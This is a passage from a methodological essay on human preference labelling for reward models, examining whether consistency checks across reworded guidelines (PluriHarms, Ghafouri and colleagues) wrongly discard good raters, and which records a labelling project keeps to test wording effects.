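A consistency check across wordings works only if the wordings are equivalent, which is the point in dispute when labels change with a guideline. One researcher judged whether the *PluriHarms* pairs were equivalent. In one pair that counted as equivalent, the first question is about which degrees are most common among senior executives at the bank Goldman Sachs, and the second is about where its chief executive went to college. They are equivalent only because both are harmless. If raters had been judging intrusions on privacy, the question about one person might well deserve a higher score than the question about a group.

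In another pair, both prompts ask how to find weaknesses in an app, but only one adds "without exploiting them." For a pair about self-injury, the researchers expected a lower harm rating when the prompt stated a protective purpose. A rater who applied the same rule to the app prompts would have a reason to score them differently. For the app pair, 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart.

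The *PluriHarms* data also lack a baseline. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so we can't tell how far the scores would have drifted if the wording had stayed the same. The PRISM cases show that scores can drift a long way. Repeating an identical item is a safer test than rewording it, because nobody has to judge whether the two versions are equivalent. Even then, what the rater is judging may change. If she uses the scale to compare the replies on her screen, the same greeting could be the best reply on one occasion and the worst on another.

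Most of the evidence concerns the wording of the prompts people rated, not the wording of the guideline. For guidelines, Ghafouri and colleagues list "Rate the harmfulness of this prompt" and "How dangerous is this prompt?" as a valid pair of rewordings, though they note that the two words may have different associations. A request for an insulting joke could be fairly harmful but not at all dangerous, so someone who scored it 60 for harmfulness and 10 for danger would fail the check despite answering both questions correctly. Ghafouri and colleagues do reject some pairs, such as "accurate" and "accurate and complete", because the longer wording adds a criterion.

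The difficulty comes from their notation, which gives each rater one underlying preference for each item and treats the wording of the instructions as a condition of measurement, like the time of day. A rater who finds the long answer about antibiotics more helpful and the short one more accurate has two stable judgements, so the notation needs a separate preference for each target.

If a project wrongly treats two questions as equivalent, the filter can remove its best raters. Suppose it treats "helpful" and "accurate" as paraphrases. Raters who notice the mistake about how long colds last may choose the long answer as more helpful and the short one as more accurate, and the project discards them as inconsistent. Raters who miss the mistake choose the long answer both times, so the project keeps them.

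Even when two wordings are equivalent, consistency checks miss raters who judge a different construct, as Ghafouri and colleagues themselves say. Imagine 100 raters, of whom 40 understand "helpful" as the project intended, 30 consistently take it to mean "kind", and 30 answer at random. The project asks about one pair of answers with two equivalent wordings and discards anyone whose choices differ. On average, 15 of the random raters pass by luck, and the other 70 raters all pass. The filter removes some noise, but it also gives the misreading more influence, because the raters who misread the word now make up 35% of those remaining instead of 30%.

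Their argument is strongest when neither the guideline nor the rater has a settled target. Even then, a guideline that sets the weights might produce usable labels from a rater the filter would discard.

### When the noise assumption is defensible

Treating wording effects as noise is reasonable if the wordings are meant to measure the same thing, their effects are as likely to favour one answer as another, and those effects do not depend on features of the answers such as length or tone. It is also fairly safe for pairs in which one answer is strongly preferred. If the true gap is 3, a wording effect of 0.5 against the preferred answer lowers its share from 95% to 92%, and the ranking stays the same. If the true gap is 0.2, the same effect reverses the ranking.

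A developer can check these conditions only if the dataset contains the right records:

| What to record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The guideline version behind each label, with its full text | Comparing labels by version, or using the guideline as an input |
| Shared items that raters label under every version | Separating the effect of the guideline from differences between items |
| Paraphrase conditions, with raters assigned at random | Separating a change of target from an accident of phrasing |
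| Some identical repeats by the same rater | Measuring how much answers vary when nothing has changed |

Shared items are easy to overlook, as Anthropic's separate prompts for helpfulness and harm show.

Agreement between raters is a poor way to look for wording effects. Take one pair of answers, and let *s₁* and *s₂* be the shares that choose A under two wordings. Two raters with different wordings agree less often than two raters with the same wording, on average, and the difference is exactly

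*(s₁ − s₂)²*.

For the two routes this is 0.86², or about 74 percentage points, which is easy to notice. For a drop from 62% to 54% it is 0.08², or less than one point, even though an 8-point drop could reverse many close comparisons. A project should therefore compare the shares themselves, item by item, and note which way they changed.

The project's next step depends on the comparison. If the shares differ no more between guideline versions than between random halves of the raters who used one version, the project can pool the labels. If they differ about as much between paraphrases as between versions, phrasing is the more likely cause, and the project can average over more paraphrases and check for a bias common to them. If they differ much more between versions than between paraphrases, especially on items that the definitions treat differently, the project should include the guideline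 in the reward model's input.

The extra labels are usually the largest cost of these checks. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. They chose their two datasets because one person had rated similar prompts more than once, and they note that more widely used RLHF datasets lack the repeated items or varied wordings that such checks need. Recording the guideline version with each label costs almost nothing during labelling, but the version may be impossible to reconstruct afterwards.
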